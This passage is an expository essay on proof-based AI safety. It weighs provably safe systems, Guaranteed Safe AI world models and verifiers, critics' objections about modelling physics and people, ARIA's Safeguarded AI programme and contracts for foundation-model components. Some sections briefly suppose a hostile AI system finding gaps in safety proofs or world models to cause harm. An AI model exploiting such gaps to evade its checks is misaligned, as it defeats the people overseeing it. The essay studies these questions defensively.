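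F3269 includes a design with several backups, such as one that avoids the ground and one that keeps the aircraft out of forbidden airspace. Both may need to act at once. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, so it may enter forbidden airspace to avoid hitting the ground.

For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires an active system to recognise every situation in which it must return control to the driver, and the manufacturer must declare these types of situation. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally at least ten seconds after the request. At 20 m/s the car travels 200 m in ten seconds, and the system must keep driving safely even though it is about to leave its operating domain or has already left it.

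Commercial aviation also sets a numerical target, under which a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if its probability is no more than one in a billion per flight hour. Trial runs alone, such as the 194 for the underwater vehicle's monitor, can't show that a monitor is this reliable. Even if the monitor never missed a violation, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation to establish such a rate with 95% confidence.

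## The argument over how far proofs can protect against AI failures in the physical world

The proofs described so far each concern one machine with one job, such as a car that has to stop or an aircraft that has to stay on a taxiway. Some researchers want to use proofs much more broadly, to keep highly capable AI systems from causing harm. Critics doubt that anyone can describe the physical world well enough for this to work.

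### Running only programs that carry a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, start from a limit that intelligence doesn't remove. However capable an AI system becomes, "it can't do what is provably impossible". Proofs are also much easier to check than to find. The checker for Metamath, a large library of formal proofs, is only 300 lines long, so people can rely on a proof without trusting or understanding the AI system that found it. They propose three steps:

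1. AI systems discover useful algorithms and knowledge.
2. AI systems turn these into proof-carrying code, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification.
3. Manufacturers build hardware that checks the proof and refuses to run anything without one.

The hardware would include drones, DNA synthesisers and the chips that run AI. People would keep control of the specifications, and AI would not help write the proof checker.

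Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. An AI system would learn a skill as a network and then convert it into ordinary code. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with a physicist who can usually program a rocket-steering algorithm she has discovered, but not the image processing by which she recognises her mother. Interpreting images from a car's camera takes the second kind of skill, so perception is hard to replace with verified code as well as hard to verify.

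Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI system may find. This is right for a computer that the axioms describe completely, but a physical machine can be safe without a proof or unsafe despite one. If the axioms for the braking car leave out the road's grip, nobody can prove that it stops within 30 m, although it does so on every dry road. If the axioms include a dry road, the proof exists, but the car still slides on ice.

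One of their suggested applications has the second problem. Hardware with a built-in satellite positioning module would run AI only in permitted places, which they say could "provably guarantee non-proliferation". But a module that meets its specification could still compute a false position from spoofed signals, as aircraft receivers have done. They recognise the general difficulty and include among their open problems provably valid sensors and a way to bound the error when a formal model represents physical hardware.

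### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, relative to the world model.

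In contract terms, the world model is the assumption. For the braking car, it would contain the equations of motion and the limit on sensor error, and the specification would forbid hitting the obstacle.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data and the program |
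| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test against models from science |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

One system can mix levels. They suggest that engineers might want level 5 for sensors but would have to accept a lower level for social phenomena. Taken literally, level 5 for a distance sensor means the car must be safe whatever the sensor reports, which a car that depends on that sensor can achieve only by not moving.

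Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect a perfect world model. They want it to represent its own uncertainty, to overestimate the possible effects where feasible, and to allow checks at run time. A footnote gives a simple case, with a bound of the same form as the earlier one for a car on an unknown route. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

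(1 − ε)ⁿ

A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in a million, the bound for an hour is 96.5%, but if ε is one in 10,000, it is 2.7%. Meeting the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours would require an ε of about 3 in 100 trillion.

Trial runs can't establish a rate that small, so some other argument would have to, and the footnote doesn't give one. The limit ε also has to hold in the conditions the machine will face, and an attacker will look for situations where the model is wrong.

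### Physics and starting conditions

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an early objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who thought a safety proof might lose its relevance "when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories appear completely accurate in some domains, and that a specification can require the system to stay inside them. The reply is convincing. The failures in the racing car's hallway, on the 737 MAX and in closed freeway lanes involved no unknown physics. The car's sensor model, for example, left out reflections from shiny surfaces, which engineers already understand.

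In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) makes a more practical case, starting with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to rule out design errors in part of the lander's computer system, but their proofs did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to about 40%. The rover example shows how much engineers verify today, but not that they couldn't verify more.

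He tries to show that with an argument about biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesisers that won't run without a proof of safety. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity, covered 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Getting the starting conditions would be as hard. A map of a cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole brain at that detail would need about a million times as much.

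Dickson is right that nobody can simulate a person in this way, but a safety proof doesn't always require it. A designer can prove that a robot arm never pushes harder than a certain force without modelling the body it might hit, if somebody has measured how much force injures people. There is no such simple limit for a new virus. Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes the same point about biology, and describes the necessary progress as "like a thousand years".

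Unknown starting conditions are also a problem for much simpler machines, such as the braking car, which can't measure the road's grip in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't be enough to tell whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts cautiously from data, but this brings back the statistical assumptions that a proof was supposed to improve on.

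### Conservative models and restricted settings

The main reply is that an incomplete model can still be safe to use, as long as it covers everything that can really happen, even if it also covers things that can't. Dalrymple and colleagues would model people this way. The world model would include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would have to show that the system is safe under every behaviour in the set.

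It is hard to keep the set of behaviors the model allows small enough for the car to get anywhere. Suppose the model lets a pedestrian step in front of the braking car at any moment. At 15 km/h the car needs about 2 m to stop, so it must be going slower than 15 km/h when it is 2 m from the pedestrian, and slower still as it gets closer. It can therefore never drive past the pedestrian. To let the car pass, the designer has to limit how quickly people in the model can step into the road, and a running child may exceed that limit.

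Critics put the same problem more strongly. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by one of its proponents, asks how anyone would produce such a set for human psychology, to prove that an AI system won't manipulate people. Another commenter calls the claim that useful conservative models are feasible "risible". That is too broad, since engineers already write such models for driving by assuming that the car in front may brake as hard as physics allows, but nobody has shown how to write one for persuasion.

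A second reply is to use powerful AI only where people can model its effects. Hatfield-Dodds objects that anyone who accepts this restriction will lose out to competitors who don't, and the first commenter asks what fraction of economically valuable work would remain. Both points are fair, and they concern cost and competition more than logic. A restriction also has to hold in practice. A fence can keep people out of a robot's work area, but Waymo's experience with flooded roads and construction zones shows how hard it is to keep a vehicle on public roads inside its operating domain.

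Dalrymple and colleagues add that an AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must rely on good predictions, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This argument is weak because a hostile system needs predictions only for the plan it chooses, while a safety proof has to cover every plan it might choose. The system's accurate predictions may also come from a network that no human can audit.

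### Guarantees, estimates and stated assumptions

Dickson writes that supporters of these approaches hope to guarantee failure rates of 0%. Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme (described below), answered that guaranteed safe AI requires only a quantified bound on the probability of harm. Each is right about a different paper. Dickson cites a passage from Tegmark and Omohundro, who do write of a guaranteed solution, while the 2024 definition explicitly allows bounds on probability. But a probability of harm calculated from a doubtful world model is still an estimate, however rigorous the calculation, like those engineers already make of how likely a bridge is to fail.

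The strongest reply is that every method of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, and in a world model they are at least written down. Someone who tests a car for a million miles assumes that future traffic will resemble past traffic, but can run the test without stating that assumption. Once an assumption is written down, other engineers can criticise it and a monitor can check it. The comment that run-time monitoring would be "entirely pointless" for someone who believed in the guarantee is mistaken, because a conditional guarantee needs a monitor to check that its conditions hold.

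Still, a world model contains only the assumptions its builders put into it. The survey of 104 papers found few assumptions about sensing and perception, even though the researchers had formal models. Dickson raises the related problem that a proof describes a hardware design, and the buyer has to know that the physical machine matches it. His opponents agree; Ammann lists this among the open challenges in *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 programme document.

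### What cheaper proofs change

Formal proof used to be extremely laborious. According to ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years. In a large 2025 benchmark, general-purpose language models had to write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. In 2026, AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of major results in mathematics and computer science.

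Tegmark and Omohundro correctly predicted in 2023 that AI would soon transform theorem proving. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but he argued that the hardest work comes earlier, in modelling and specification, where he saw much less evidence of progress. The benchmark can't settle that disagreement because it supplies the specification. Faster proof search would have let Ivanov's team verify more of their racing-car controllers, but it wouldn't have helped them find out about the reflective walls.

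Both sides have therefore moved towards the same problem. Ammann writes that as verification scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". She wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. AI could help find hidden assumptions by proposing situations the engineers forgot, though nobody can prove that such a list is complete.

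### ARIA's turn to cybersecurity

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government research funder, has committed £59 million to a programme that Dalrymple designed around these ideas. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams received funding to develop quantitative safety guarantees for safety-critical uses of AI.

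In November 2025 the programme cancelled a strand on specialised AI systems and put the money into general tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications, although the existing projects continue to their scheduled end. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, now lists eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in total funding. Dalrymple has become an adviser, and Ammann directs the programme, which ends in late 2027.

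ARIA attributes the change to unexpectedly fast AI progress. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple adds that results come sooner in information technology. Neither cites a failure of physical modelling, so the change isn't evidence for Dickson's view. The change does mean the programme will provide less evidence about physical systems than first planned.

Cybersecurity suits proof because engineers can, in principle, specify everything a program may do with the data it receives. ARIA limits the claim to attacks that consist of "sending bits through wires", and excludes those that rely on deceived staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks from hardware. It estimates that the included attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Even within these limits, ARIA warns that specifications may be incomplete and assumptions may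 fail. In its call, it therefore planned eight-week cycles in which teams build and verify for six weeks, and an independent team then spends a week trying to break the result.

### Contracts for components built on foundation models

Machines in the physical world are starting to use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as language models and models that interpret images. Researchers currently cannot prove much about such a network directly. The October 2026 agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes to surround it with contracts instead. The network would turn sensor data into an explicit description of objects and their relations, and ordinary software would reason about that description.

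The contract would state the sensor quality, weather, delays and operating domain that the component needs, and the accuracy, calibration and response time expected of its output. A component that reports a pedestrian should also report the evidence, how long the observation remains valid and how uncertain it is. The agenda states that these contracts are not formal guarantees by themselves. They document what a component should do, and somebody still has to gather evidence that it does.

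Foundation models may also draft the contracts, for instance by extracting requirements from documents or suggesting missing assumptions. The agenda treats the models as assistants whose drafts need independent checks. These checks cover correct syntax, consistent types, whether all the conditions can hold at once, links to the system's requirements, and agreement with observed behaviour. Only the last check compares the contract with the world, and it can reveal a missing assumption only if the observations include a case where the assumption fails.

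When an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown" or a degraded status so the rest of the system can respond. This would help with a blocked camera or an obviously uncertain classification, but not with a silent failure such as the racing car's missing lidar beams.
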